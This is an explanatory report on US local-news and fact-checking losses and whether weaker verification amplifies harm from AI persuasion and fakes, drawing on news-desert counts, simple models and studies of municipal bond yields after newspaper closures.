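# Does the decline of independent fact-finding make persuasive AI more harmful?

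## What are verification institutions, and how much have they weakened?

Newspapers, local broadcasters and fact-checking groups employ people to find out what is true and publish it. In the United States, many of these organisations have closed or shrunk since the early 2000s. More recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become good at changing people's minds in conversation and have made it cheap to produce false reports, documents, voices and videos. The question is whether a given amount of AI persuasion or fakery does more damage where these organisations have closed or shrunk.

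Suppose a Facebook post falsely claims that a rural county's clerk steered a road-repair contract to her brother's company. If the county has a weekly paper with a reporter, that reporter probably attended the meeting where the commissioners voted on the contract, or can get the minutes. She can call the clerk and the company, ask for the payment records, and publish what she finds under her own name. If she makes a mistake, the clerk can complain to the paper, which prints a correction. In a county without a reporter, residents have only the post, the clerk's denial and one another's opinions of the clerk to go on.

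A resident could do the same work, since most meetings are open and anyone can request documents under public-records laws. But it takes days and some knowledge of which documents to request, and the findings end up as one more Facebook post, perhaps from someone with a known grudge. A reporter has the time because she is paid to do the work. She also has more credibility than the neighbour because she and the paper have no stake in the contract and will be there next week to answer for what they printed. The same reporting habits work against the clerk when the accusation is true.

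A verification institution is an organisation that finds out and publishes what is true independently of the parties concerned. Some are more independent than others. Many small papers get part of their income from the legal notices that local governments pay them to print, so they depend partly on the goodwill of the people they cover. The Aurelia Star in Iowa shut in February 2025 after the county's supervisors voted not to carry public notices in it, according to Metzger's *State of Local News Report* (2025). Courts and state auditors also establish facts, within narrower limits, but the recent losses have been mainly among news organisations and fact-checkers.

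### Persuasion, fabrication and amplification

Persuasion means changing people's minds, whether by true or false means. A chatbot that uses accurate budget figures to win a voter over on a school levy is persuading her. Fabrication means presenting made-up material as real, such as a false report, an invented document, or a faked voice, image or video. Either can happen without the other. A fake recording of a town clerk might convince nobody and still force her to spend a week denying it, while accurate but one-sided facts might change a great many votes. A newspaper can show that a recording is fake, but it can answer a one-sided argument only by supplying what the argument left out.

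Amplification is the claim that a given amount of AI persuasion or fabrication does more damage where verification institutions are weak than where they are strong. AI persuasion and weak verification could both be harmful without this being true. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that 10 in 100 residents of a county with a newspaper believe the story about the clerk, and that an AI-run campaign of fake posts raises this to 13. In a county without a newspaper, 20 in 100 believe it to begin with, and the same campaign raises this to 23. The second county is worse off before and after, but the campaign did the same damage in both, adding three believers per 100 residents. If the campaign had instead raised the second county from 20 to 28, it would have added eight, and the extra five would be amplification. If S₀ and S₁ are the shares of believers in the strongly checked county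 without and with the campaign, and W₀ and W₁ are the same shares in the weakly checked one, amplification means that W₁ − W₀ is greater than S₁ − S₀.

If the first picture is right, funding local papers would still help, by bringing the 20 down towards 10, but it would not protect against AI in particular. If the second is right, it would, and each closure would make every later advance in machine persuasion more harmful. We can't determine which is right from a study showing that people without a newspaper believe more falsehoods, or from an experiment showing that AI changes minds, because each measures only one of the two factors.

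### Counting the losses

The Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism counts local news outlets in each US county. Its central measure is the news desert, a county with no locally based source of news. Zach Metzger, who directs the project, specifies in *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) that the source must be professional. The survey covers newspapers, digital-only sites, ethnic media, local news networks, public broadcasters and, since 2026, commercial television.

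Other researchers count only newspapers, which makes local news look considerably scarcer. According to Metzger's 2025 figures, 88 million Americans lived in a county with at most one newspaper, but only about 50 million lived in one with at most one local news source of any kind.

By October 2026 there were 238 news deserts, or roughly one US county in thirteen. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that the number had risen by 26 in a year, mostly in the Midwest. That is the largest one-year rise in records going back at least five years, up from a rise of six the year before. Adding television to the list of qualifying media cannot have caused the jump, since it can only reduce the number of news deserts.

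The new deserts result from the closure or merger of 170 newspapers between July 2025 and August 2026, nearly three a week, up from 148 in the previous report. Fischer (2026), in *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive*, puts the increase in pace at about 15%, which may be slightly high because the later window is longer than twelve months. Illinois alone lost 30 papers, and a 130-mile stretch across five counties in the south of the state now has essentially no local journalism. Large chains drove earlier waves of closures, but this time the ten biggest companies accounted for less than a tenth of the losses. Most of the rest came from midsize chains and small independent owners whose margins could not absorb an 18% rise in the price of newsprint on top of falling revenue. Their websites did little to help, as visits to local papers' sites have dropped by half, according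 to the Medill release in Editor & Publisher, *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026).

New outlets have opened as well. Medill found 75 startups in the latest year and about 300 over five years, most of them digital. Some are substantial. The Baltimore Banner, which began in 2022, now has 100 journalists. But they open mainly in cities. More than 90% of the digital-only sites in the 2025 count were in metropolitan counties, while almost 80% of news deserts were predominantly rural. News deserts also have a lower median household income than the country as a whole ($61,595 against $77,719), and fewer of their adults hold a bachelor's degree (20.5% against 36.2%). These differences make it harder to isolate how lacking a newspaper affects people's beliefs.

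In 2005 just over 150 counties had no local news source. The number of newspapers in the country has fallen from nearly 9,000 that year to about 5,400 now. The total has hardly changed since the 2025 report despite the 170 losses, presumably because new titles and late additions to the database offset many of them, so it only roughly measures year-to-year change.

Newspaper employment fell much further than the number of titles. Metzger reports from federal labour statistics that the industry had 365,460 jobs in 2005 and 91,550 in 2024, a loss of three quarters. Those figures include printers, drivers and advertising staff, so they do not measure reporting directly. Newspapers employed 71% of all US reporters in 2005, but only 29% of the country's nearly 42,000 journalists in 2024, or about 12,000 people. Some of the others moved to digital publishers and broadcasters, though digital publishers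 cut more than 1,800 journalists between 2023 and 2024. Newspaper job losses continued in 2025. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*, Metzger's article in the ReportEarth newsletter, suggests that the closure of small independent papers could be causing these losses.

### Papers with hardly any reporters

A county becomes a news desert only when it loses its last local outlet, but long before then a newspaper can lose nearly all its reporters and still publish on schedule. The Merced Sun-Star, in California's Central Valley, prints three times a week in a city of about 90,000 people. In November 2025 its owner, McClatchy, laid off the entire staff except one reporting fellow, Aysha Pettigrew, whose salary came from a University of California programme. Poynter (2026), the journalism institute, describes her as the paper's only full-time reporter and says that on some days she has five stories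 worth covering and time for two. Merced has more than one newspaper and does not count as a news desert. Checking a false story about a Merced official would have to compete with other stories for Pettigrew's time.

The Southern Illinoisan, a regional paper in Marion, Illinois, has three news reporters to cover an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined, and no one on its staff routinely gets to the outlying counties. In 2025 there were 1,525 US counties with exactly one local news source, usually a weekly. Counts of outlets don't show how many people work at them.

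The Local Journalist Index is an attempt to count reporters instead of news outlets. The campaign group Rebuild Local News produces it with Muck Rack, a company that sells public-relations software. It estimates "local journalist equivalents" from how often journalists publish, for what kind of outlet and about which places, adjusting for part-timers and people who write for several outlets. In June 2026, Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) put the national average at 7.8 per 100,000 residents, down 81% from roughly 40 in 2002. It also found that in 77% of counties, no article about education in the first quarter of 2026 mentioned a local community by name.

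The second finding deserves some caution. The analysts began with 4.2 million articles, kept the 181,949 (about 4%) with a confirmed local signal, and sorted those by topic partly with AI. The filter might easily miss a newspaper whose only online edition is a scan or PDF, as is the case for one thriving weekly in Carmel. The publishers advise care in comparing the 2026 figure with the previous year's 8.2 because they changed their method. They also have a cause to advance. Even so, errors of this kind would have to be enormous to reverse the overall trend, which agrees with the federal job figures.

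The index's most direct evidence on the hollowed-out papers is a comparison that Poynter reports. Among counties with some local papers but few journalists, 75% produced no local health or education coverage, compared with half of counties with more journalists. Having a newspaper is therefore a poor guide to whether anybody checks things, and a study that sorts counties only by whether they have one will put some badly covered places in the group with strong verification. That would tend to understate the real difference between the groups.

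### Fact-checkers, public stations and television

Fact-checking groups assess claims already in circulation. From 2016, Meta, the largest social media company and the owner of Facebook and Instagram, paid outside groups to rate posts. When a group rated a post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Poynter argued in a headline that month that the retreat "severs a last link to fact-based news" in news deserts. Poynter had an interest in the programme because it owns PolitiFact, one of the groups Meta paid.

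Professional fact-checkers concentrate on national and state politicians and on posts that spread widely, so they would seldom have checked a rumour about a county clerk. Meta's decision to end their labels therefore changed little for rumours of that kind. It matters more for a faked video of a senator, because a Facebook user in a county without a newspaper could once have seen a fact-checker's label on the video itself.

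Fact-checking groups sell little to the public, and most depend on some mixture of grants, contracts with technology companies and support from a parent newsroom. Meta had been among the largest sources of income for many of them, so its decision cut their budgets as well as their audience.

A few months later, in July 2025, public broadcasting lost its federal money when Congress took back more than $1 billion that it had already allocated to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting for the next two fiscal years. The corporation passed federal funds to local radio and television stations. According to Metzger's review of station accounts, about two thirds of stations had received more than 10% of their funding from the corporation, and about one in ten had received more than 40%. The most dependent stations tended to serve poor and rural areas, where other donors are scarce.

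In 2025, signals from public radio stations and their repeaters reached 82% of news desert counties, so many people there could still hear regional reporting, though little about their own county. In nine other counties, a public station was the only local news source. KOTZ, in Kotzebue, Alaska, is the only source of local news for a region larger than Indiana. It has one reporter, and federal funds supplied about 40% of its budget. As of October 2025, no station had closed because of the federal funding cut, though the head of National Public Radio estimated that 70 to 80 might. By then, foundations had planned $36.5 million in emergency support, a small fraction of the lost funding.

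Local television has more money than newspapers or public radio, but its newsrooms are merging. Medill counted 678 commercial TV newsrooms in 2026. The ten largest owners control 75% of them, and mergers had eliminated at least ten newsrooms by October. Nexstar, one of the largest owners, completed its $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna in March 2026, but lawsuits by state attorneys general and the satellite company DirecTV have delayed the integration of the two businesses, according to the Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026). Of Tegna's 48 newsrooms, 33 are in areas where Nexstar also operates. Also in March, a local company took over the Indianapolis station WRTV, and most of the station's staff of about 60 immediately lost their jobs.

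It is less clear that mergers weaken verification than that closures do. The news director of Fox59, one of two Indianapolis stations that Nexstar already runs together, says the combination lets it cover more than any rival. But the city's public editor, who writes about its media for local readers, hears complaints that the news repeats itself from night to morning. A second newsroom can also catch the first one's mistakes, a benefit that hours of output do not measure, while two channels that share a newsroom give viewers the same account.

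### Outside the United States

The American figures do not represent the rest of the world. Canada has seen a similar decline, and by early 2025 the Local News Research Project at Toronto Metropolitan University had counted more than 500 closures of local outlets since 2008. Britain has also lost many local papers, but the BBC gets most of its income from a household licence fee, so a collapse in advertising does not threaten it as it does a commercial publisher. Where a government or its allies control most of the press, a newspaper's closure may remove very little checking, because the newspaper did little to begin with. Fact-checking groups there can be among the few independent bodies left. Meta's January 2025 announcement applied only to the United States, so groups elsewhere were spared for the time being, but they remained dependent on a company that had just shown how quickly it could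 withdraw.

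## Why would weaker checking make persuasive AI more harmful?

Weaker checking would make persuasive AI more harmful only if newspapers and fact-checkers limit the harm from false claims and AI could do more damage without them. They could limit that harm in four ways: deterring people from lying, correcting false claims that have spread, supplying true information that competes with false claims, and confirming that genuine evidence is genuine.

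### Four ways that checking limits harm

The prospect of being caught can deter people from lying. If the author of the post about the county clerk had expected a reporter to trace it to him, he might have decided that the lie wasn't worth the damage to his reputation. News organisations also risk their reputations. After CBS based a report about George W. Bush's National Guard service on fraudulent documents, it fired or asked for the resignations of the segment's producer and two executives (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008, *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*). Deterrence is hard to observe because the lies it prevents never appear, so researchers look for it indirectly, for instance by asking whether companies break more rules after their local newspaper closes.

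Correction deals with false claims already in circulation. The reporter gets the county's payment records, finds that the brother's company made the lowest of three bids, and publishes that. Some of the people who saw the post will see her article, and some of those will believe it. Experiments on fact-checks try to measure how many people believe the correction. Each correction takes hours of work, so a large number of AI-made claims would strain this kind of checking the most.

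A newspaper also limits harm through ordinary reporting that never mentions the false claim. Residents who read in March that the commissioners chose the lowest bid have a reason to doubt a June post claiming that the clerk fixed the contract. This coverage protects them against claims that fact-checkers never get to. It is also the only way a newspaper can counter a one-sided argument built from accurate facts.

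Suppose the clerk is guilty, and a resident records her promising her brother the contract. She says AI made the recording. A reporter can ask for the original file and find out who else was in the room. If no reporter does this, residents have to choose between the clerk's word and the word of the person who recorded her. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage she gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. She can benefit even if nobody makes a fake, because residents know convincing fakes exist.

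### Who expects amplification and who doubts it

The most direct claim that weaker checking makes persuasive AI more harmful comes from a campaigner for local news. In *Written Testimony of Steven Waldman, President of Rebuild Local News*, Waldman (2026) told the US Senate's Commerce Committee that national newsrooms may be able to catch deepfakes (realistic AI-made video or audio) when the story is big. But locally, he said, "if there are no watchdogs, deepfakes will run rampant".

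That is plausible, but he gives almost no evidence for it. The only source he cites there is a 2023 press release from the broadcasters' trade association welcoming a committee vote on a media bill.

Waldman also argues that AI systems become less reliable where there are few reporters. *Worried about AI?*, his essay for people who fund democracy projects, says that a chatbot with little local material to draw on tends to take an answer from a weaker source, such as Reddit, instead of responding that it lacks the information. His testimony cites a study in which a third of a chatbot's answers about elections in Switzerland and Germany contained errors such as wrong dates. But that study dates from 2023, and a shortage of reporting can't fully explain the errors, because plenty of newspapers covered those elections.

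The same essay describes a real town that lost its paper. After the Ogdensburg Journal in northern New York closed, a local Republican leader, James Reagan, complained that people were turning to unsigned accusations on Facebook and anonymous blogs. "There is no one to sort out the truth from the fiction," he said. A nearby publisher later revived the paper. The people of Ogdensburg seem to have been worse off without it, but they were spreading rumours without AI. The case is therefore evidence about how much false belief there is in a town without a paper before AI has any effect, but not about how much AI would add.

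The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, estimates in *‘News Deserts’ Could Impact Midterm Elections* (2022) that 2.7 million citizens of voting age lived in counties without a local newspaper. Voting rules can differ between counties, so these people need local information that national media seldom provide. If a county official makes a mistake and fixes it, but no outlet reports the fix, the mistake can become the basis for a story about fraud. The analysis does not discuss AI. The center's later *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* quotes the computer scientist Ron Rivest calling generative AI "an amplifier", but he means that it lets an adversary produce more with less effort, which would be true whatever the state of the local press.

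By contrast, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so producing it more cheaply should change little. Most internet users see very little of it. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions seek it out, and they already have more than they can read. People could fake photographs long before generative AI, and reaching an audience still costs money. Because reliable content is so much more common, they estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance.

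In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that traditional influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, had mattered far more than AI in the 2024 elections. By then they accepted that a conversation with an AI system can change someone's opinions, but they doubted that many people would have such conversations outside paid experiments.

Parts of this argument depend on the institutions that are disappearing. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that misinformation is rare in rich democracies thanks to journalists, fact-checkers and other experts, and they warn that most of their evidence comes from countries with competitive media. Simon and Altay say that news sources avoid using AI to mislead because competitors would expose them, and that people believe a poor-quality video from the BBC because they trust the BBC to have authenticated it. A county without reporters has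 no competitor to expose misleading sources and no local equivalent of the BBC. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could have more impact where few messages circulate, though they see no reason why it would do better there than authentic content. AI could therefore have done little harm where news media are strong and still do more where they are weak.

Most experts on misinformation think that partisanship and identity largely determine who believes it, and that a lack of access to reliable information plays a negligible part. This counts directly against the idea that weaker checking makes persuasive AI more harmful. If believers are rejecting good information they could easily get, closing a newspaper they didn't read won't make them easier for AI to mislead.

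### How the arithmetic depends on the checkers

Even if checking limits harm, whether weak checking makes AI more harmful depends on how checkers respond when false claims increase. The following examples use hypothetical numbers to compare a county with strong checking to one with weak checking. In each county, people make 100 false claims a year without AI and 1,000 with it.

Suppose checkers catch a fixed share of false claims, 80% in the strong county and 50% in the weak one, however many there are. Or suppose they can do only a fixed number of checks a year, 80 in the strong county and 50 in the weak one.

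| | Uncaught without AI | Uncaught with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, strong (80% caught) | 20 | 200 | 180 |
| Fixed share, weak (50% caught) | 50 | 500 | 450 |
| Fixed capacity, strong (80 checks) | 20 | 920 | 900 |
| Fixed capacity, weak (50 checks) | 50 | 950 | 900 |

If checkers catch a fixed share of claims, AI adds 270 more uncaught claims in the weak county than in the strong one, so weaker checking amplifies AI's effect. A researcher who compared percentage increases would miss this, because AI multiplies uncaught claims by ten in both counties. If checkers can catch only a fixed number of claims, AI adds 900 uncaught claims in each county, so there is no amplification. The weak county has 30 more uncaught claims than the strong one both before and after AI.

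The fixed-share model fits software that recognises new copies of a claim someone has already debunked, and residents who know their county well enough to spot a false story themselves. A newsroom with three reporters is closer to the fixed-capacity model, since its staff have only so many hours. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes the same constraint in scientific peer review, where filtering works only while the effort per check, multiplied by the number of things to check, stays within the community's capacity.

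AI has made that condition harder to meet. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models write false or misleading articles and an AI agent with web search check them. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from about 4 for the most expensive model to 169 for the cheapest. At those prices a newspaper could check 1,000 articles for about $180, so money is a minor obstacle. But the agent could use only public information on the web, and it could not settle claims that needed an expert or private records. Claims about a county clerk will often be of that kind, and a person has to spend time checking them.

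If each county can check only a fixed number of claims, weaker checking does amplify the harm from AI, but only over a limited range. If people made only 50 false claims without AI and 80 with it, the strong county would catch all of them either way, while the weak county would go from missing none to missing 30. Once there are more than 80 claims, the gap stops growing. Weak checking would then matter most while AI-made falsehoods were still fairly scarce.

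Deterrence works differently because it affects how many lies people tell. Suppose a lie gains its author 20, but he would lose 100 if exposed. The chance of exposure is 30% in the strong county and 5% in the weak one, so his expected loss from exposure is 30 in the strong county and 5 in the weak one. Producing the lie costs 40 without AI and 1 with it.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong checking (30% chance of exposure) | 20 − 40 − 30 = −50 | 20 − 1 − 30 = −11 |
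| Weak checking (5% chance of exposure) | 20 − 40 − 5 = −25 | 20 − 1 − 5 = +14 |

The liar gains from the lie only where AI and weak checking coincide. This is the most extreme form of amplification, since AI causes no lies in the strong county. With AI, the liar gains whenever the chance of exposure is below 19%, so a newspaper could lose many of its reporters with no visible effect until losing one more pushes the chance below that threshold.

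Fake messages can be cheap to produce. Before a US primary election, a political operative commissioned a fake phone message in President Biden's voice, telling voters to "save your vote" for the general election. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression*. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) points out that cheap tools also let more people make fakes and keep trying until the result looks right.

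However, the result depends on two assumptions that often fail. First, the lie must have been expensive to make before AI. A typed rumour never cost anything, so it was already worth telling in the weak county, and AI changes nothing. The example applies better to forged recordings and documents. Second, the liar must have something to lose. Simon and Altay note that many producers of misinformation have no reputation to protect. A county weekly is unlikely to deter a foreign propaganda agency, for example. If the author lost only 10 from exposure instead of 100, the AI-made lie would gain him 16 in the strong county and 18.5 in the weak one, so he would tell it in both.

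Sceptics also object that a false claim harms nobody until someone sees it. Suppose that checkers catch a fixed share of false claims, but residents of either county have time to notice only 50 uncaught claims a year. AI then raises the number they notice from 20 to 50 in the strong county but adds nothing in the weak county, where they were already noticing 50. If attention is that limited, AI adds more harm where checking is strong.

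### Can rivals do the checking instead?

A county without a newspaper still has people with a motive to expose a lie. A company that lost a road contract would want to prove that the county clerk had cheated, and the clerk would want to clear her name. Economists have studied when such people can be relied on to bring out the truth.

The standard analysis is by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, a persuasion game, a decision-maker relies on information from people with a stake in the outcome. These people can withhold facts but can't misstate them, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report.

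Residents can learn the truth even from a single interested party. Suppose the clerk holds the invoices for the road repairs, which might show anything from a fair price to double the fair price. If the price was fair, she will publish them, so residents can infer from her silence that she overpaid. But then a clerk who had overpaid only slightly would also publish, to show that she had not overpaid by more. The same reasoning applies at each higher price, until silence can only mean that she paid double. This works only if residents know that she has the invoices, know what she wants them to believe, and think the matter through.

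Competition between opposed parties makes the public's task easier. If the losing bidder also has the invoices, one side gains from publishing them, whatever they show. For this to work, according to Gentzkow and Shapiro, in every possible situation at least one party must want the public to hold accurate beliefs, and the public must hear from all the parties.

A nineteenth-century scandal illustrates both the theory and its limits. When the New York Sun reported that the Crédit Mobilier company had bribed members of Congress, most of them Republicans, some Republican newspapers called the story a lie. For weeks their readers were much less likely to learn the main facts, which Democratic and independent papers kept reporting. Eventually the Republican papers printed just as many of the facts, presumably because their editors feared that readers would find out elsewhere and stop trusting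 them. Even people who read only one paper then learned the truth, but only because other papers were reporting it.

Readers' preferences can weaken this effect. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, model readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed. On divisive subjects, competing newspapers slant their stories towards opposite extremes. Readers could still get an unbiased picture by reading all of them, but not by reading only one.

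Cheap fabrication undermines the more basic assumption that parties cannot misstate the facts. If the clerk can produce convincing fake invoices for a dollar and her opponent can do the same with bank statements, residents learn little from the documents or from anyone's silence, and are left with what they already thought of the two people. Documents remain useful evidence if forgery is expensive or if someone is likely to catch it. Before AI, the expense of forgery gave some protection even to a county without a reporter. Now that AI has made forgery cheap, only places where someone checks the documents are still protected.

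AI persuasion that relies on accurate facts does not violate the assumption. If a chatbot makes a one-sided but truthful case for a school levy, the theory suggests that residents need to hear an equally good case from the other side. They may not hear one in a small county where the levy's opponents have no organisation or money, unless a newspaper supplies it.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also explain why checking can deteriorate before the last newspaper closes. In their model, a low-quality newspaper chooses whether to pay for reporting. If it has no rival, readers never find out which stories it missed, so it has no reason to pay. If a rival reports those stories, readers notice the gap and think less of the newspaper, which gives it a reason to invest. The model leaves out owners who care about good reporting for its own sake, but it suggests that a county's only newspaper may check less than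 it would with a rival. Their earlier paper, *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005), similarly predicts less bias where readers get independent evidence of the truth.

### Observations that would separate the models

The number of false claims that newsrooms and fact-checkers debunk is the easiest thing to observe. If they catch a fixed share of false claims, that number should rise roughly in step with the total made. If their capacity is fixed, it should stay flat as AI-made claims multiply.

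If reporters deter people from attempting fabrications, fake recordings of local officials should have increased more in counties with few reporters than in similar counties with many since voice cloning became cheap. The difference should be largest for fabrications that used to be expensive and for authors with a local reputation to lose. Anonymous and foreign material should have increased by about the same amount everywhere. Without deterrence, this pattern should not appear.

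Newspaper closures offer a more direct test of amplification. Researchers could measure how much false belief rises after a closure, relative to similar places that kept their paper, and compare closures before and after AI became cheap. If checkers catch a fixed share of false claims, or if the risk of being caught deters people from making them, recent closures should do more damage than earlier ones. If checkers can handle only a fixed number of claims and already had too many, the damage should be about the same. Surveys of what people believe would be a better measure than counts of false claims, because residents may never notice most of the claims.

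A count of fabrications would have to come from sources other than the press, such as platforms' records or court files, because reporters discover many of the fakes that become publicly known. A count based on news stories could therefore be highest in the counties with the most reporters, even if those counties had the least fabrication.

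## What did losing a newspaper do to public finances and misconduct?

Several teams have looked for signs that local newspapers deter misconduct by checking whether officials, companies and financial advisers behave worse after a paper closes. Using mostly American data, they found that waste and misconduct increased, usually modestly.

### Separating the closure from the town's decline

Newspapers often close in places that are already in trouble. If a town's main employer leaves, local shops advertise less and the paper may fold. The town also collects less tax, so lenders see it as a riskier borrower. Someone comparing towns with and without newspapers could then blame the closure for damage caused by the employer's departure. Comparing one town before and after its paper closed would not solve the problem, because other things change over the same years.

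Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Researchers measure how much something changed in places that lost a newspaper, then subtract how much it changed over the same period in similar places that did not. The result is their estimate of the closures' effect.

The best-known study of this kind, *Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020), is about what local governments pay to borrow. Counties, cities and school districts sell bonds to pay for schools, roads and water systems. Investors ask for a higher yield, or annual return, if they think the borrower is wasteful or might not repay. The study compared the yields on new bonds in counties that lost a daily newspaper with yields on bonds from other counties in the same state and year.

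| | Before the closure | After the closure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties that lost a newspaper | 4.047% | 3.556% | −0.491 points |
| Matched counties | 4.062% | 3.526% | −0.536 points |

Interest rates were falling across the country, so borrowing became cheaper both in counties that lost a newspaper and in the matched counties. But yields fell by 0.045 percentage points (4.5 basis points) less in the counties that lost a newspaper. This gap is the difference-in-differences estimate of the closures' effect. Looking only at the counties that lost a newspaper would wrongly suggest that closures reduce borrowing costs.

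The method accounts for lasting differences between the two groups and for changes that affect both. It assumes that, without the newspaper closures, yields in both groups would have moved in parallel. A factory closing in one county just before its newspaper folds would break that assumption. Researchers therefore check whether yields in the two groups moved together before the newspaper closures, and look for newspaper closures with a cause outside the county.

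Craigslist, the classified advertising website, made newspaper closures more likely for reasons that had little to do with how well a nearby county was governed. It began in San Francisco in the 1990s and spread to other cities over the next 10 to 15 years, taking much of the advertising for jobs, flats and used cars that newspapers had relied on. One estimate puts local papers' losses at $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. Researchers can first estimate how much Craigslist's arrival raised the chance of a closure, then check whether borrowing costs rose where that chance increased. This method works only if Craigslist affected borrowing costs through newspaper closures and in no other way.

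### The cost of borrowing

Gao and colleagues tracked American daily newspapers from 1996 to 2015. They counted a closure whenever the number of dailies in a county fell, and studied the 204 closures in counties that had previously had three or fewer dailies. Some of these were not closures in the ordinary sense. Of the 296 papers that dropped out of their data, 152 had cut back to fewer than four issues a week and 59 had merged with another paper.

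The researchers measured yields starting three years after a newspaper closed, because investors rarely trade municipal bonds and prices react slowly. After adjusting for each bond's size, maturity and credit rating, and for the county's population, income and job growth, they estimated that a closure raised yields by 5.5 basis points on new bonds and 6.4 basis points on bonds already trading between investors.

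Nearly all of this increase came from revenue bonds, which governments repay from the income of a particular project, such as a hospital. Yields on new revenue bonds rose by 10.6 basis points. Yields on general obligation bonds, which are backed by local taxes, rose by about 2 basis points, which could easily have been due to chance. The difference makes sense if newspapers protect lenders by watching how officials spend money, since states seldom regulate revenue bonds and the cash from these bonds is easier to misuse.

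The study's most quoted figure is that a newspaper closure costs a local government $650,000 each time it borrows. This comes from adding ten basis points, or 0.1%, to the yearly interest on an average bond issue of about $65 million, which is $65,000 a year over an average of roughly ten years. But ten basis points is close to the estimate for revenue bonds. The estimate for all bonds is 5.5 basis points, which comes to about $36,000 a year, or $360,000 in total. Either total is a small share of a $65 million loan. The increase in yield is about an eighth of the gap between the safest municipal bonds and those just below investment grade.

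#### Could local decline explain it?

Counties that lost a paper were slightly richer than those that did not, and their employment grew slightly faster, at 0.75% a year versus 0.59%. Most of the closures, 147 of 204, happened outside recession years. General economic decline is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the researchers also tested it in other ways, mostly using revenue bonds.

One study compared each county that lost a newspaper with a neighbour of similar population that had its own. Bond yields rose by 6.4 basis points in the county with the closure and hardly moved in its neighbour, whereas a regional slump should have raised yields in both.

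The researchers also looked at counties with at least four dailies, where losing one should matter less. A closure had no detectable effect on yields in those counties, but raised them by 10.3 basis points in counties with three or fewer. If a weak economy were causing both the closures and the higher yields, it should have raised yields in both groups. The comparison is imperfect because counties with four or more dailies are large and urban, and might withstand a slump better.

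The Craigslist test is hard to interpret because it measures the effect of Craigslist's arrival, which led to a closure in only about one county in ten. In counties within 30 miles, the arrival raised the probability of a closure by 9.6 percentage points, and yields rose by 4.2 basis points. Within 90 miles, yields rose by 6.1 basis points. If closures alone were responsible, each would have raised yields by 4.2 ÷ 0.096, or about 44 basis points, and by about 61 on the wider radius. These figures are four to six times the main estimate for revenue bonds, though Gao and colleagues treat the Craigslist results as agreeing with their other estimates.

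A more likely explanation is that Craigslist also took advertising from the papers that survived, leaving them less to spend on reporters. If so, the test supports the broader claim that weaker newspapers make borrowing more expensive, but it exaggerates the effect of an actual closure. The matched counties in the other tests would also have had declining newspapers, so those tests probably understate the benefit of a fully staffed paper.

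#### Why lenders ask for more

Lenders might charge more after a newspaper closes because officials waste more money when nobody is watching, making default more likely, or because lenders know less about the borrower. The study found signs of both. Bond insurance helps test the default explanation, because an insurer repays the lender if the local government can't. Before 2008, closures had no clear effect on the yields of insured bonds. After the financial crisis ruined or weakened most of the insurers, closures raised those yields by 6.6 basis points.

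Local governments also made more expensive borrowing choices after closures. They became more likely to replace old debt early, which usually loses money, and to negotiate a bond sale with one bank instead of inviting competing bids. The annual chance that a government would refinance a given bond early rose by 0.42 percentage points, from a base of about 3%.

The evidence on government spending is weaker. Counties that had lost a paper had about four more local government employees per 1,000 residents, and about $85 more tax revenue per person, than other counties in the same year. But this comparison doesn't account for differences that existed before the closures, so some of these governments may always have been larger.

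After a newspaper closed, prices for the same bond varied about 5% more from one trade to the next, which suggests that investors knew less and were less sure what the bond was worth.

A closure did more damage in states that were already badly governed. Gao and colleagues measured governance indirectly, by the distance between a state's capital and its main centres of population, because earlier research had found more corruption where the capital is remote. A closure raised yields by 12.3 basis points in states with isolated capitals and by 5.5 elsewhere. Good state oversight presumably catches some of what a newspaper would have caught. Widespread internet use gave no clear protection.

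#### The Cincinnati Post

The Cincinnati Post, which had about 25,000 subscribers, closed in 2007. It had reported that a city manager altered internal audits of city workers, and it had covered a lawsuit accusing the city of conspiring with churches to evict poor families. Its circulation had been falling, but it closed when it did in large part because a 30-year operating agreement with its rival, the Cincinnati Enquirer, was ending. A sudden downturn in the city therefore can't easily explain the timing.

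After the Post closed, the gap between yields on new local bonds and on comparable US government debt widened by an average of 66 basis points, twelve times the study's main estimate. Most of that increase probably had nothing to do with the closure, because the financial crisis began soon afterward and the same gap widened by 37 basis points in the matched counties that lost no newspaper. The case shows what a local paper did for its readers, but it is a poor guide to how much losing one raises borrowing costs.

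The study's main estimates have been stable. A September 2018 working paper by Gao, Lee and Murphy (2018) already included the estimates of 5.5 and 10.6 basis points and $650,000. By October, a revised version had added the insured-bond test and a comparison of the same bonds before and after a closure, which showed a larger increase, of 11 basis points.

### Does the shortage of local news cost $1.1 billion a year?

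Rebuild Local News, the campaign group behind the Local Journalist Index, has used these results to estimate how much extra interest local governments in news deserts pay nationwide each year. The estimate appears in *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, by the group's research director, Matthew Baker, and Dermot Murphy, one of the three researchers on the 2020 study.

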